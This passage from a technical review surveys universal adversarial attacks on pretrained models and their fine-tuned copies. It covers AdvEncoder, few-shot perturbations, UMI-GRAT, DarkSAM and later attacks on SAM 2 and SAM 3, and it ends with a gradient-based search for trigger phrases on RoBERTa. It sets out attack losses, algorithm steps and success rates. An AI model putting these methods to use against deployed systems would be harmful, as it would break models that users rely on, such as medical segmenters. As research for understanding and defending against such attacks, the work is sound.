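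Pictures from the user's own task gave no advantage over ImageNet either. Against STL10 classifiers on ImageNet-trained encoders, a perturbation computed on STL10 averaged 54.2%, while one computed on ImageNet averaged 64.3%. Against traffic-sign classifiers on the same encoders, the figures were 74.2% with traffic signs and 78.3% with ImageNet. The variety and number of pictures may matter more than how closely they resemble those in the user's task. STL10 has only 5,000 labelled training pictures, and Zhou and colleagues found that the perturbation generally worked better as they added surrogate pictures.

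The encoder's training method also matters, though less predictably than the paper suggests. The paper describes MoCo and SimCLR as more robust and SupCon as one of the weaker methods. This is true of the CIFAR-10-trained encoders, where the averages are 61.0% for MoCo v2+, 66.7% for SimCLR and 88.4% for SupCon. But on ImageNet-trained encoders, SupCon has the lowest average of all 14 methods, at 66.9%. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) later tested ResNet-50 encoders on ImageNet and found that universal perturbations cut accuracy, relative to clean accuracy, by 38% for MoCo v3 and 50% for SwAV. MoCo v3 also does better than SwAV in Zhou and colleagues' ImageNet results, but only by about four points.

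In a 2026 defence study, a second group, Lei and colleagues, measured how much AdvEncoder reduces the accuracy of undefended encoders. They used the same budget, with CIFAR-10 as surrogate data. Across 11 encoders trained on CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell from 93.3% to 22.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.4% to 13.1% on house numbers, but only from 82.6% to 52.0% on STL10. In the original tests with this surrogate data, the perturbation was also least effective on STL10 out of the four tasks.

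### Image retrieval

A retrieval system returns the stored pictures whose features are closest to the query's, so it depends on the encoder even more directly than a classifier does. Zhou and colleagues attacked the queries and measured mean average precision over the top ten results, which is high when the returned pictures belong to the query's class.

| Task | Clean queries | With the perturbation | With the patch |
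|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 63–81% | 22–25% | 20–27% |
| Traffic signs | 84–94% | 31–46% | 10–14% |

The ranges cover six encoders attacked using CIFAR-10 as surrogate data. According to the paper's text, these encoders were trained on CIFAR-10, but the numbers match the appendix's results for encoders trained on ImageNet.

The difference between the two forms of attack is clearest on traffic signs, where the perturbation left a third to a half of the original precision and the patch left at most about a sixth.

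### The test after full fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they fine-tuned the whole encoder. They trained MoCo v2+ encoders further on ten classes from each of the four datasets, applied the same attack and report that it still performed excellently. The results cover only one of the 14 training methods and appear only in a chart, without printed values. They support the claim that the attack can still work after full fine-tuning, but give little idea of how much less effective it usually becomes.

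*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* offers some indirect support. After six ResNet-18 encoders were fine-tuned on STL10, its attack still moved an average of 97% of pictures into a class the attacker chose. However, the attack generates a new perturbation for each picture, which is easier than using one perturbation for all of them. The paper attributes the result to how little the encoders' weights changed, and fine-tuning on a dataset as small as STL10 may well change them less than a larger task would.

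### Why the first-layer attack did badly in this comparison

Zhou and colleagues compared AdvEncoder with earlier attacks on six ImageNet-trained encoders, using CIFAR-10 as surrogate data and STL10 as the user's task. They ran the earlier attacks that need class predictions on a complete model, with an output layer trained on the encoder's own training data.

| Attack | Range over six encoders | Average |
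|---|---|---|
| AdvEncoder, patch | 82–91% | 88.2% |
| AdvEncoder, perturbation | 53–62% | 56.3% |
| Adversarial patch (2017) | 35–79% | 53.0% |
| Fast Feature Fool | 46–52% | 48.8% |
| Classic universal perturbation (2016) | 42–49% | 45.8% |
| L4A, two layers | 30–47% | 42.3% |
| L4A, first layer and noise | 31–54% | 40.0% |
| L4A, first layer | 25–47% | 32.1% |

In Ban and Dong's own tests, the full version of L4A, with noise, averaged 77.80% on ResNet-50 and clearly beat both Fast Feature Fool and the classic perturbation, but here it did worse than both.

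Different definitions of success explain only a little of this gap. Ban and Dong counted every error, including those on clean pictures. Zhou and colleagues cannot have done so, because the weakest method they compared against scores 7% on a classifier that gets more than a third of clean STL10 pictures wrong. Excluding errors on clean pictures, Ban and Dong's 77.80% means that the attack made about 74% of correct answers wrong, still far above 40%.

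The budget was about a fifth smaller, at 10/255 instead of 12.75/255, which should weaken any perturbation but is unlikely to halve the success rate. *Downstream Transfer Attack* also used 10/255, and L4A still reached almost 95% on its MAE transformer.

The choice of surrogate data probably also matters little. Zhou and colleagues used small CIFAR-10 images and Ban and Dong used ImageNet, but Ban and Dong found that pure noise worked almost as well as photographs. Hu and colleagues later ran L4A on four very different image sets, from small photographs to handwritten characters, and its success rate against one of their few-shot classifiers stayed between 42.6% and 47.9%.

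The encoders are the most likely cause. Zhou and colleagues' encoders use ResNet-18, which is much smaller than Ban and Dong's networks, and were trained with different methods. L4A's success had already varied widely with the training method, and L4A was weak on some MoCo and DINO encoders. Here the full version of L4A does worst on DINO, at 31%, and best on SimCLR, at 54%. Zhou and colleagues do not report adjusting L4A's settings for the new encoders, and unadjusted settings could have weakened it further. Their comparison is good evidence that AdvEncoder is the stronger attack on these six encoders, but it does not show that L4A is weak in general.

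### Few-shot classifiers

A few-shot classifier must recognise new classes from very few examples. In a "5-way 1-shot" task, it receives one labelled picture from each of five classes that were not in the base model's training data, then classifies other pictures from those classes. A "5-way 5-shot" task provides five labelled pictures of each class.

Hu and colleagues downloaded models made with six training methods from three families. Fine-tuning methods train a new output layer on the few examples. Meta-learning methods train the base model on many small tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Metric methods compare features without training a new output layer. The base models were ResNet-12 and ResNet-18 networks trained on mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 training classes, or on the larger tieredImageNet. The attacker had the base model but not its training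 data, and normally used CIFAR-FS, a set of small photographs, instead. The budget was again 10/255, and each result is an average over 2,000 tasks.

The study began with GAP, a 2018 method that trains a generator to make a model's output layer give wrong answers. In its original paper, GAP had an average success rate of 89.43% on three networks attacked on the task they were trained for. On few-shot tasks, it reached between 40.9% and 66.5% on the two mini-ImageNet models in the study's main comparison, a loss of 23 to 48 percentage points. The study reports this as a relative loss of "at least 25%". GAP could not attack the metric methods, because they have no fixed output layer.

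This comparison exaggerates the difficulty somewhat. Hu and colleagues took the 89.43% from the earlier paper, which used much larger networks and a task with 1,000 classes. Their own tasks have only five classes, so the practical ceiling on the error rate is 80%. Their paper describes attack success only as the rate of fooling the classifier and gives no accuracy on clean pictures, so it is hard to say how many of the errors GAP caused. The result also depends on the surrogate data. With bird photographs in place of CIFAR-FS, GAP reached 68.5% on one-shot tasks, up from 47.7%.

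### Task shift and semantic shift

Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to two differences between the base model's task and the user's. The first, task shift, is a change in the number of classes, the number of examples and the output layer. The second, semantic shift, is a change in what the pictures show, since the new classes do not overlap with the old ones.

One experiment isolated task shift by building new tasks from 100 more pictures of each of the 64 classes used to train the base model. The content stayed the same, while the number of classes varied from 5 to 64 and the number of examples from 1 to 20. The perturbation became less successful as the tasks became less like the original one. Part of that decline is arithmetic, because the practical ceiling on the success rate is 98% with 64 classes and 80% with five. Success rates would therefore tend to fall with fewer classes even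 if the perturbation damaged the features equally.

The tests of semantic shift kept the form of the task constant and changed the images. The attack became less successful as either the user's data or the attacker's surrogate data became less like the base model's training data.

The cross-dataset tests contain a more extreme example. The attacker used the base model's real training pictures, but the user's one-shot tasks consisted of handwritten characters. GAP depends on the old output layer, and its success rate fell to 20.1% on the plain fine-tuning model despite the real training data. AdvEncoder reached 64.4%, and Hu and colleagues' own method reached 76.4%.

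### From 65% to 82% in four steps

Hu and colleagues developed their method in stages and tested each version on a ResNet-12 trained on mini-ImageNet. Like AdvEncoder, every version trains a generator that produces one perturbation. The versions differ in the classifier the generator learns to fool.

| Classifier used to compute the perturbation | Attacker's pictures | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
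| Base model's 64-class output layer | CIFAR-FS | 65.07% | 61.73% |
| New linear layer for each small task | CIFAR-FS | 70.87% | 68.87% |
| New linear layer for each small task | Base model's training data | 76.75% | 74.67% |
| Class prototypes | CIFAR-FS | 80.04% | 77.69% |
| Class prototypes, revised loss | CIFAR-FS | 81.56% | 79.00% |

Addressing task shift accounts for the increase from 65.07% to 70.87%. The attacker draws many 5-way 1-shot tasks from the surrogate data, trains a small linear classifier for each one, and adjusts the generator so that the perturbation fools all these classifiers. Hu and colleagues varied the number of classes and examples in these practice tasks and found that the perturbation worked about equally well if the tasks had roughly the same form as the real one.

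Some of this gain may not come from the form of the task. The loss for the 65.07% version, as written in the paper, compares the predictions of a mini-ImageNet output layer with CIFAR-FS labels, although the two datasets have different classes. Training a new classifier on CIFAR-FS removes this mismatch.

The 76.75% version is a diagnostic, because it uses training data that the attacker is assumed not to have. With everything else unchanged, using that data improves the result by 5.9 points.

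Prototypes more than make up for its absence. A prototype is the average of the encoder's features for the labelled pictures of a class. If f(x) stands for the features of picture x and c_k for the prototype of class k, the probability that x belongs to class k is

p(k | x) = exp(cos(f(x), c_k)) / Σₘ exp(cos(f(x), c_m))

so each picture goes to the class whose prototype points in the most similar direction, and there is no output layer to train. Hu and colleagues argue that a good encoder gives unfamiliar pictures features that resemble those of its training data. A linear layer trained on surrogate labels corrects this tendency and ties the perturbation to the surrogate classes. Prototypes leave the features as the encoder produced them, and success rises to 80.04%.

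The remaining 1.5 points come from taking the logarithm of the loss and from label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's weight to the other classes. At 81.56%, the attack has reached the level of a classifier that ignores its input, so it has little room left to improve against this model.

Most of the gain from prototypes over the 65.07% version could come from changing the direction of the features, whatever classifier the user later builds on them. Hu and colleagues also trained their generator only to reduce the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features, without practice tasks or prototypes. This reached 79.32% on one-shot tasks, about two points below the full method. Training it to increase the squared distance between the features, which can grow without any change of direction, reached 64.19%.

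AdvEncoder's results are consistent with this interpretation, since its feature term also uses cosine similarity. It uses no information about few-shot tasks, yet it scored 76.68% on the same model, about the same as the diagnostic version that used the real training data. With ResNet-12, it averaged 66.1% on one-shot tasks across the six training methods and both training datasets, compared with 72.5% for Hu and colleagues' method. The gap ranged from almost zero to 16.5 points.

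### Which missing knowledge hurts the attacker most

Not knowing the user's classes and output layer weakens attacks the most, but mainly those that rely on the base model's output layer. GAP's 20.1% on handwritten characters shows this most clearly, because its attacker had all the right training data. AdvEncoder and the prototype method avoid most of this loss by attacking the features.

Once an attack does that, lacking the training data weakens it much less. Hu and colleagues ran their finished method on 12 mini-ImageNet models, once with CIFAR-FS and once with the real training data. On one-shot tasks, the real data added an average of 4.5 points. It added only 0.07 points on the model used for the ablation, where the attack was already at its ceiling, but 16 points on a ResNet-18 trained with the metric method ProtoNet. With only handwritten characters, the attack still reached 76.3%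 on the ablation model's ordinary picture tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, too, the encoder's own training pictures were not always the best choice.

These conclusions apply mainly to frozen encoders. The few-shot study and AdvEncoder's main experiments both build new classifiers on the features of an encoder that the attacker also has. Neither paper gives numbers for how much of the attack would remain after full fine-tuning. Lacking the training data may also weaken the attack more in that case, if a perturbation fitted to poor surrogate data is closer to failing before fine-tuning begins.

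### Later attacks with one shared perturbation

Research since 2025 has applied the idea of disturbing features with one fixed pattern to larger models. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed universal perturbations for CLIP encoders. Their basic loss is the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features, and they were surprised that it alone could match earlier attacks designed specifically for CLIP.

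Their addition is to compute the perturbation on many encoders, using a collection of 16, 32 or 64. Running all of them at every step would be slow, so the program picks a quarter of them each time. It scores encoder i by

Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where Rᵢ is a running average of the similarity that remains under the perturbation, nᵢ is the number of times the program has picked that encoder, and n is the total number of picks. It therefore favours encoders that the perturbation does not yet fool and those that it has rarely tried. Huang and colleagues report that one perturbation, with a budget of 12/255, works across datasets, tasks and CLIP models, and that it transfers better as the collection grows. *LAMP* (2026) uses the same budget against models that take several pictures at once. Its authors learn a perturbation on one public model, with the image encoder and language model frozen, and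 apply it to others.

*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) uses no surrogate data at all. Instead, it draws sample images from the perturbation itself while computing it. The paper tests its perturbations on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so the results do not show how well they would work on fine-tuned copies.

A single perturbation is much less reliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, the attacker does not know the user's classes, so they choose a target picture instead of a target label and try to give every perturbed input the same features as that picture. The attack succeeds if the classifier puts the input in the same class as the target picture. The paper compares one shared perturbation with its usual method, which generates a new perturbation for each input, on seven encoders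 trained on CIFAR-10, with animal photographs as surrogate data.

| User's task | One shared perturbation | New perturbation for each input |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 99.98% |
| STL10 | 76.1% | 99.92% |
| Animal photographs | 9.1% | 99.97% |

The shared perturbation's success rate also varied greatly between encoders. On STL10 it was 0.2% for BYOL and 99.9% for VIbCReg. It was lowest on the animal photographs, even though the perturbation had been computed on the dataset they came from. A targeted perturbation is harder to share than an untargeted one because it has to move the features of very different pictures to the same place, which one fixed pattern often cannot do, while an untargeted one only has to move them out of their original class.

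## Segmentation models: a precomputed start followed by a few live steps

An attacker can compute one universal perturbation in advance and use it as the starting point for a short optimisation on each new input. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests this on fine-tuned copies of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public model from Meta that outlines objects in pictures. The method is called UMI-GRAT, for "universal meta-initialized and gradient robust adversarial attack". On CT scans, it left the fine-tuned copy almost unable to outline organs, but nearly all of the gain over a standard attack came from the per-input optimisation. The precomputed pattern mattered more on ordinary photographs.

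### What SAM does and what users change

SAM takes a picture and a prompt, such as a point on an object or a box around it, and returns a mask that marks the object's pixels. A large image encoder turns the picture into features, a small prompt encoder does the same for the prompt, and a small mask decoder combines both sets of features into the mask.

People who adapt SAM to a new task usually fine-tune the image encoder and train the much smaller prompt encoder and mask decoder from scratch. The attacker cannot predict the retrained parts, so Xia and colleagues attack only the image encoder, looking for a perturbation that moves an image's features as far as possible from their clean values. AdvEncoder ignores the output layer for the same reason.

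The targets were three existing adaptations of SAM. One outlines 13 types of organ in abdominal CT scans and uses ViT-B, the smallest of SAM's three encoders, fine-tuned with LoRA. The other two find shadows and camouflaged objects and use the largest encoder, ViT-H, fine-tuned with adapters. These experiments therefore do not cover full fine-tuning.

### The universal starting perturbation

The offline stage searches for a single perturbation δ that fools the base model on most images and becomes strong after a few updates on a particular image. The model counts as fooled on an image if the image's features move by more than a threshold λ. Ideally, the attacker would pursue the second goal using the fine-tuned copy and the user's own pictures, but has neither. Xia and colleagues use the public SAM and natural photographs instead, so nothing in the offline stage simulates fine-tuning.

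The computation keeps two working versions of δ, one for each goal:

1. Start with δ = 0. At the beginning of each round, set both versions equal to the current δ.
2. Take the next photograph. Move the first version by five gradient steps that increase the distance between the clean and the perturbed features.
3. On the same photograph, give the second version the smallest extra change that pushes the distance past λ.
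4. After all the photographs, move δ by the average of the two versions' changes.
5. Repeat for seven rounds.

The photographs number 20,000, half from ImageNet and half from SA-1B, the collection on which Meta trained SAM. The encoder is ViT-H.

Step 3 closely resembles the 2016 algorithm. Step 4 uses Reptile, a method from meta-learning, which is the training of starting points that improve quickly. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the two versions at the end of a round, the update is

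δ ← δ + η · ½ [(δ₁ − δ) + (δ₂ − δ)]

Xia and colleagues set η to 1, which makes the new δ the average of δ₁ and δ₂. Suppose one pixel of δ has the value 2. If that pixel is 6 in δ₁ and 4 in δ₂, it becomes 5 in the new δ. If it is 6 in δ₁ and −2 in δ₂, the changes cancel and it stays at 2. The pattern therefore changes most where the two goals lead to the same change.

### One adaptation step and ten attack steps

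The online stage begins when the attacker receives the picture to be attacked. The precomputed start comes from photographs, but this picture may be a CT scan, so the attacker changes it with a single step of size 4 that brings the average of its features closer to the average for natural photographs. (The printed algorithm has the opposite sign, which would move the features further away, but this is probably a misprint.) The attacker adds this change to the precomputed start and clips the result to the budget, ε = 10 on the 0–255 scale.

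The attack then takes ten gradient steps of size 2 on the public SAM, without querying the fine-tuned copy. This online stage takes about a third of a second per image. The ten steps can move a pixel's perturbation from −10 to +10, the full width of the budget, so they can completely overwrite the precomputed start.

### Why the gradients diverge after fine-tuning

A gradient computed on the base model points in a somewhat different direction from one computed on the copy. Write Fᵢ for the rate at which the output of layer i changes with its input in the base model, and Hᵢ for the amount by which fine-tuning alters that rate. The gradient with respect to the pixels contains the product of these rates over all layers. With two layers, the base model's product is F₂F₁, while the copy's is

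(F₂ + H₂)(F₁ + H₁) = F₂F₁ + F₂H₁ + H₂F₁ + H₂H₁

The attacker knows only the first of the four terms on the right. Suppose that for one pixel F₁ is 0.5 and F₂ is 0.4. Their product is 0.2, so the attacker raises the pixel. If fine-tuning lowers the first rate by 0.6, to −0.1, the copy's product is −0.04, and the attacker should have lowered the pixel. Because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, it pushes this pixel the wrong way at full strength, as it did for the reversed weights in the linear classifier.

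Xia and colleagues state the general version as a proposition, which follows directly from the chain rule and does not predict how large the deviation will be. Their measurements are more informative. A standard attack moved the features much less on the CT and shadow copies than on the base model. It moved them almost as far on the camouflage copy as on the base model, probably because that copy's images and task are close to SAM's original ones.

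The attacker cannot know Hᵢ, so the online loss puts random numbers in its place. Let dᵢ be the difference between the perturbed and the clean outputs of layer i, and let m be the last layer. A standard feature attack makes ‖dₘ‖ as large as possible. Xia and colleagues instead

maximise ‖dₘ + (1/(m−1)) Σᵢ rᵢdᵢ‖

where the sum runs over the earlier layers and each rᵢ is Gaussian noise. Each of the ten steps uses one such noisy gradient. A change to a pixel that helps only under the base model's exact gradient gets inconsistent support from step to step, so the method favours changes that help under many possible versions of the model.

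This random noise is only a rough model of fine-tuning because it scales with the base model's gradients, whereas real fine-tuning can change a layer in ways unrelated to them. The loss may also work partly because its added terms reward disturbance in the earlier layers, which L4A also targets and which fine-tuning usually changes least. The experiments do not separate this effect from robustness to changed gradients.

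### Results on CT scans, shadows and camouflage

The CT results use the Dice score, which is twice the number of pixels that the predicted and true masks share, divided by the total number of pixels in the two masks. Two masks of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels score 80%. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between the two outlines, so it rises as the prediction gets worse.

For shadows, the measure is BER, where lower is better. In shadow detection, BER normally means the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates on shadow pixels and on other pixels, although the paper expands it as "bit error rate". Under the balanced definition, a model that gives every pixel the same answer scores 50%. For camouflaged objects, a structure score measures how closely the predicted shape matches the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average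 difference between predicted and true pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The standard attack in the table is MI-FGSM, which repeats the fast gradient sign method and carries over part of each step's direction to the next. ILPD is an earlier attack on a network's intermediate features. All the attacks use the public SAM and run for ten steps with the same budget. The camouflage columns show results on COD10K, the largest of three datasets.

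| Attack | CT: Dice | CT: Hausdorff | Shadows: BER | Camouflage: structure | Camouflage: MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88 | 20.64 | 1.43 | 0.883 | 0.025 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.83 | 64.42 | 4.31 | 0.372 | 0.214 |
| Best earlier attack in each column | 25.7 | 94.48 | 5.20 | 0.366 | 0.245 |
| UMI-GRAT | 5.22 | 111.87 | 12.46 | 0.360 | 0.248 |
| UMI-GRAT with ILPD | 3.52 | 121.89 | 15.56 | 0.349 | 0.263 |

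The CT result is by far the strongest. The standard attack halves the Dice score, while UMI-GRAT removes about 94% of it.

On shadow segmentation, UMI-GRAT more than doubles the error rate of the best earlier attack, but the fine-tuned model still labels most pixels correctly. Combining UMI-GRAT with PGN, an attack that averages gradients over several nearby versions of the picture, raised the error rate to 33.98%. That figure may not be typical, because the same combination averaged 16.41% when Xia and colleagues ran the attacks five times on a subset of the data. UMI-GRAT alone reached 10.10% in those runs, not far below its result on the full set.

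The camouflage copy was already vulnerable to the standard attack, and UMI-GRAT added little. ILPD alone did slightly better on CAMO, one of the two smaller datasets, and about equally well on the other, CHAMELEON.

The main differences are too large to be due to chance. In the five repeated runs, the Dice score on CT scans averaged 31.35 under the standard attack and 2.01 under UMI-GRAT, with standard deviations of 1.11 and 0.28.

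### What the start and the loss each contribute

Xia and colleagues also added the precomputed start and the new loss to the standard attack separately.

| Version | CT: Dice | Shadows: BER | Camouflage: structure | Camouflage: MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.372 | 0.214 |
| With the precomputed start | 37.54 | 4.72 | 0.361 | 0.247 |
| With the new loss | 6.34 | 8.07 | 0.369 | 0.218 |
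| With both (UMI-GRAT) | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 | 0.248 |

On CT scans, the loss alone provides 97% of the full method's improvement over the standard attack, while the start alone lowers the Dice score by only about three points. On camouflage images, the start provides almost all of the small improvement, and the loss provides hardly any. This fits the feature measurements, since the loss is designed for diverging gradients and they barely diverge on camouflage images.

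In the shadow results, the start alone raises the error rate by 0.4 points and the loss alone raises it by 3.8, but together they raise it by 8.2, more than the sum of their separate effects. The start seems to help more once the live steps push in a direction that also works on the copy.

Xia and colleagues say the start helps more on camouflage because that copy inherits so much from the base model. Model size could also play a part, because they computed the start on ViT-H, which the camouflage and shadow copies also use as their encoder, while the CT copy uses ViT-B. A start computed on ViT-B might have helped more on CT scans.

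The paper reports no score for the precomputed perturbation on the fine-tuned copies without live steps, so it does not show that a fixed pattern is enough to attack them. The camouflage results do not show this either, because those attacks also ran ten live steps after the precomputed start. The ablation also lacks a random-noise start with the same budget, which would show how much of the benefit comes from the learned pattern and how much from not starting at zero.

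### Transfer between SAM sizes

In a separate test, Xia and colleagues attacked the three public sizes of SAM, none of them fine-tuned, on 500 pictures from SA-1B. The table gives the mean intersection over union (mIoU) under attack. Intersection over union is the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover together. For example, two 100-pixel masks that share 80 pixels cover 120 in total, so they score 67%.

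| Attack computed on | Method | Score on ViT-B | Score on ViT-L | Score on ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | MI-FGSM | 5.23 | 24.12 | 34.96 |
| ViT-B | UMI-GRAT | 2.21 | 9.27 | 15.41 |
| ViT-L | MI-FGSM | 21.11 | 4.03 | 25.10 |
| ViT-L | UMI-GRAT | 23.05 | 2.40 | 28.67 |
| ViT-H | MI-FGSM | 29.35 | 24.71 | 6.51 |
| ViT-H | UMI-GRAT | 25.26 | 18.12 | 2.25 |

Both methods work best when the target is the same size as the model used to compute the perturbation. UMI-GRAT transfers better than the standard attack from ViT-B and ViT-H, but slightly worse from ViT-L. ViT-B, the smallest model, is the best source for an attacker who does not know the target's size, since UMI-GRAT's perturbations from it leave scores of at most 15.41. The table has no scores for clean pictures, so it does not show how far each attack lowered the score.

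### Fixed patterns against SAM itself

In *SAM Meets UAP*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had already looked for one pattern that fools SAM with no live steps. They found that the usual approach, which starts from the images and tries to change their masks, worked for per-input attacks but failed for a universal one, so they started from the perturbation instead. Their contrastive loss compares the pattern's features with those of altered versions of it and with stored features of ordinary images. This favours a pattern whose features stay recognisable when it is altered and differ from those of the images.

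In *DarkSAM*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024) computed a pattern from only 100 images. An attack on SAM has to work for prompts the attacker cannot foresee, so they gave SAM ten random prompts for each image and merged the resulting masks into one target that covers most of the objects. The first part of the loss pushes SAM to treat these objects as background and the background as an object. The second part, like one of AdvEncoder's loss terms, rewards changes to fine detail, but also preserves the image's coarse shapes.

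The table shows the mIoU on SAM with the ViT-B encoder and a budget of 10/255. The scores under attack are averages over four patterns, each computed on images from one of the four datasets.

| Prompt | ADE20K | COCO | Cityscapes | SA-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, clean | 65.39 | 62.79 | 50.70 | 77.21 |
| Point, with DarkSAM | 2.91 | 6.88 | 0.22 | 7.63 |
| Box, clean | 74.59 | 79.00 | 64.60 | 89.41 |
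| Box, with DarkSAM | 10.15 | 16.88 | 3.28 | 11.33 |

One fixed pattern is therefore enough to disable the original SAM on ordinary photographs. Zhou and colleagues define the attack success rate as the drop in mIoU, in points. DarkSAM's rate was always above 50, while the earlier attacks they adapted to produce a single pattern never exceeded 13.2.

DarkSAM works on SAM but may not work on the CT copy, because its loss depends on the masks from SAM's own decoder, which the makers of the CT, shadow and camouflage copies retrained from scratch. GAP had a similar weakness on few-shot tasks. On SAM itself, a DarkSAM pattern computed with one kind of prompt can be much weaker against another. On COCO, patterns computed with point prompts lowered the score for box prompts by an average of 22 points, compared with 62 for patterns computed with box prompts.

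The DarkSAM experiments include two variants of SAM. HQ-SAM keeps SAM's weights fixed and adds a small trained part for sharper masks, while PerSAM adapts SAM to a particular object from one example picture. Patterns computed on SAM also worked on both. These variants keep SAM's encoder, and Zhou and colleagues tested them on the same natural photographs, so attacking them is much easier than attacking the CT copy.

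### SAM 2 and SAM 3

SAM 2 extends SAM to video. The user marks an object in the first frame, and the model follows it by storing features from earlier frames in a memory. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vanish into Thin Air*, found that DarkSAM lowered SAM's average score by 98.25% relative to clean images, but SAM 2's by only 22.26%. Disturbing one frame had little effect because the features stored from other frames still guided the mask.

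The study's own attack, UAP-SAM2, adds the same pattern to every frame. The pattern moves the encoder's features away from their clean values and makes the features of neighbouring frames less alike, so SAM 2's memory of earlier frames is less useful for segmenting later ones. Three versions of SAM 2 averaged an mIoU of 34% to 49% on video under this attack, compared with more than 76% on clean inputs. The attack also worked on Sam2long, a variant for long videos that changes how SAM 2 uses its memory but requires no further training. The study did not test copies fine-tuned for a particular task.

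Studies from 2026 report much larger effects on SAM 3, which can also find objects from a short text description. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) computed a pattern that lowers SAM 3's confidence that the described object is present. They computed it with the point, box and text prompts that are hardest to defeat. With text prompts, the mIoU on a set of videos fell from 68.48% to zero. With box prompts on videos from three other datasets, it stayed between 25% and 41%. They tested the pattern on SAM 3, its update SAM 3.1 and EfficientSAM3, a smaller model trained to imitate the SAM family, but again not on task-specific copies.

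In *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, Shen, Liu and Ding (2026) attacked the memory directly. Their pattern first corrupts the stored features of the marked object, then flattens the features the model uses to find it again in later frames. On DAVIS, a standard set of test videos, the pattern lowered SAM 3's score for region overlap and outline accuracy from 92.2 to 8.4. UAP-SAM2, recomputed on SAM 3 with the same training set-up, lowered it only to 55.4.

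The pattern works across prompt types because the features SAM 3 stores in memory hardly depend on the prompt. Shen and colleagues measured cosine similarities of at least 0.98 between these features for different prompts, compared with 0.61 to 0.86 for the decoder features that earlier attacks disturbed. They also computed patterns for SAM 2.1 and two unrelated video models. The method needs full access to the target's weights during the offline stage, and they did not test whether patterns computed on a base model work against its fine-tuned copies.

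*Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) comes somewhat closer to that test. It describes a pattern computed on SAM 3 that remained strong when applied unchanged to SAM 3.1. But SAM 3.1 does the same job as SAM 3 and takes the same kind of text prompt, whereas a copy fine-tuned for CT scans has a new task and a new decoder.

### Later attacks on fine-tuned copies

After 2024, researchers who attacked fine-tuned copies of SAM went back to optimising for each input. In *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise attacks with a precomputed universal pattern for needing too much of SAM's training data. Their method, VeSCA, uses 40 images from SA-1B, where Xia and colleagues used 10,000. It computes the average features of these 40 images. Each attack then starts by moving the new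 image's features towards that average and away from their clean values.

VeSCA then searches for several perturbations that disturb the encoder both individually and when mixed. The attacker picks a random mixture as the final perturbation. Qin and colleagues argue that a region of harmful perturbations is more likely than a single perturbation to overlap with the region that harms the copy.

The VeSCA experiments covered models whose encoders were unchanged, fine-tuned with adapters or fully fine-tuned. The reported improvement over earlier attacks was up to 12.7% across five datasets. These results extend the evidence to full fine-tuning, which the UMI-GRAT experiments left out. They also suggest that an attacker with time for a longer computation on each image doesn't need a universal perturbation to start from.

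## Text classifiers: trigger phrases found on the base language model

The textual counterpart of a universal perturbation is a trigger, a short phrase that an attacker inserts into any text, because the attacker cannot change a word by a barely visible amount. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, searched for triggers on a public language model and used them against classifiers fine-tuned from it. The results depended on how they had turned the model into a classifier. A set of three triggers changed about half of the correct answers with one method, but their triggers did little better than random words with the conventional method.

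### Two ways to make a classifier

The base model in these experiments was RoBERTa-large, a masked language model, which learns by filling in missing words in text. To build a conventional classifier from it, the user puts a special token at the start of each text and trains a new output layer on the model's output vector at that position, which serves as a summary of the text.

A prompt-based classifier uses the language model's own word predictions instead of a new output layer. The user adds a sentence with a gap to each text, such as "It was ___." after a film review, and chooses a word for each label, say "good" for positive and "bad" for negative. The classifier picks the label whose word the model gives the higher probability in the gap. This method works well with few labelled examples.

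Both methods fine-tune all the weights, so neither leaves a frozen encoder for the attacker to exploit.

### Searching for triggers on plain text

The attacker needs the base model and some ordinary text, but no labels. Xu and colleagues took passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, hid one word in each and inserted a candidate trigger nearby. They then looked for the trigger t that makes the hidden word y as improbable as possible:

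minimise L(t) = average of log p(y | x, t)

Here x is the passage with the gap, and p is the probability that the base model gives to the correct word.

For an image, the attacker could follow the gradient in small steps. A trigger consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the attacker can only swap one for another. The model represents each token as a vector e, called its embedding, so the gradient ∇L with respect to the current token's embedding gives an estimate of what each swap would do. The search replaces token tᵢ with the token t′ that minimises

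(e(t′) − e(tᵢ)) · ∇L

Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions and the gradient is (2, −1). A candidate that differs from the current token by (−0.3, 0.1) should change L by −0.7, and one that differs by (0.2, 0.5) should change it by −0.1, so the first is the better choice. These estimates are rough for large changes, so the program computes the actual loss for the most promising candidates. It keeps the five best triggers and moves to the next position. Each search used 512 passages.

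Prompts usually put the gap before or after the text, so Xu and colleagues hid words near the beginning or end of the passages. They made one set of all-purpose triggers, using both positions in each search, and another set with separate triggers for each position. An attacker using the second set must know whether the target's prompt puts the gap before or after the text.

Many of the triggers look like scraps of web pages, such as button labels and bits of code. Xu and colleagues suggest that these scraps were left in the training data and that the model learned misleading associations from them.

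### Results on prompt-based classifiers

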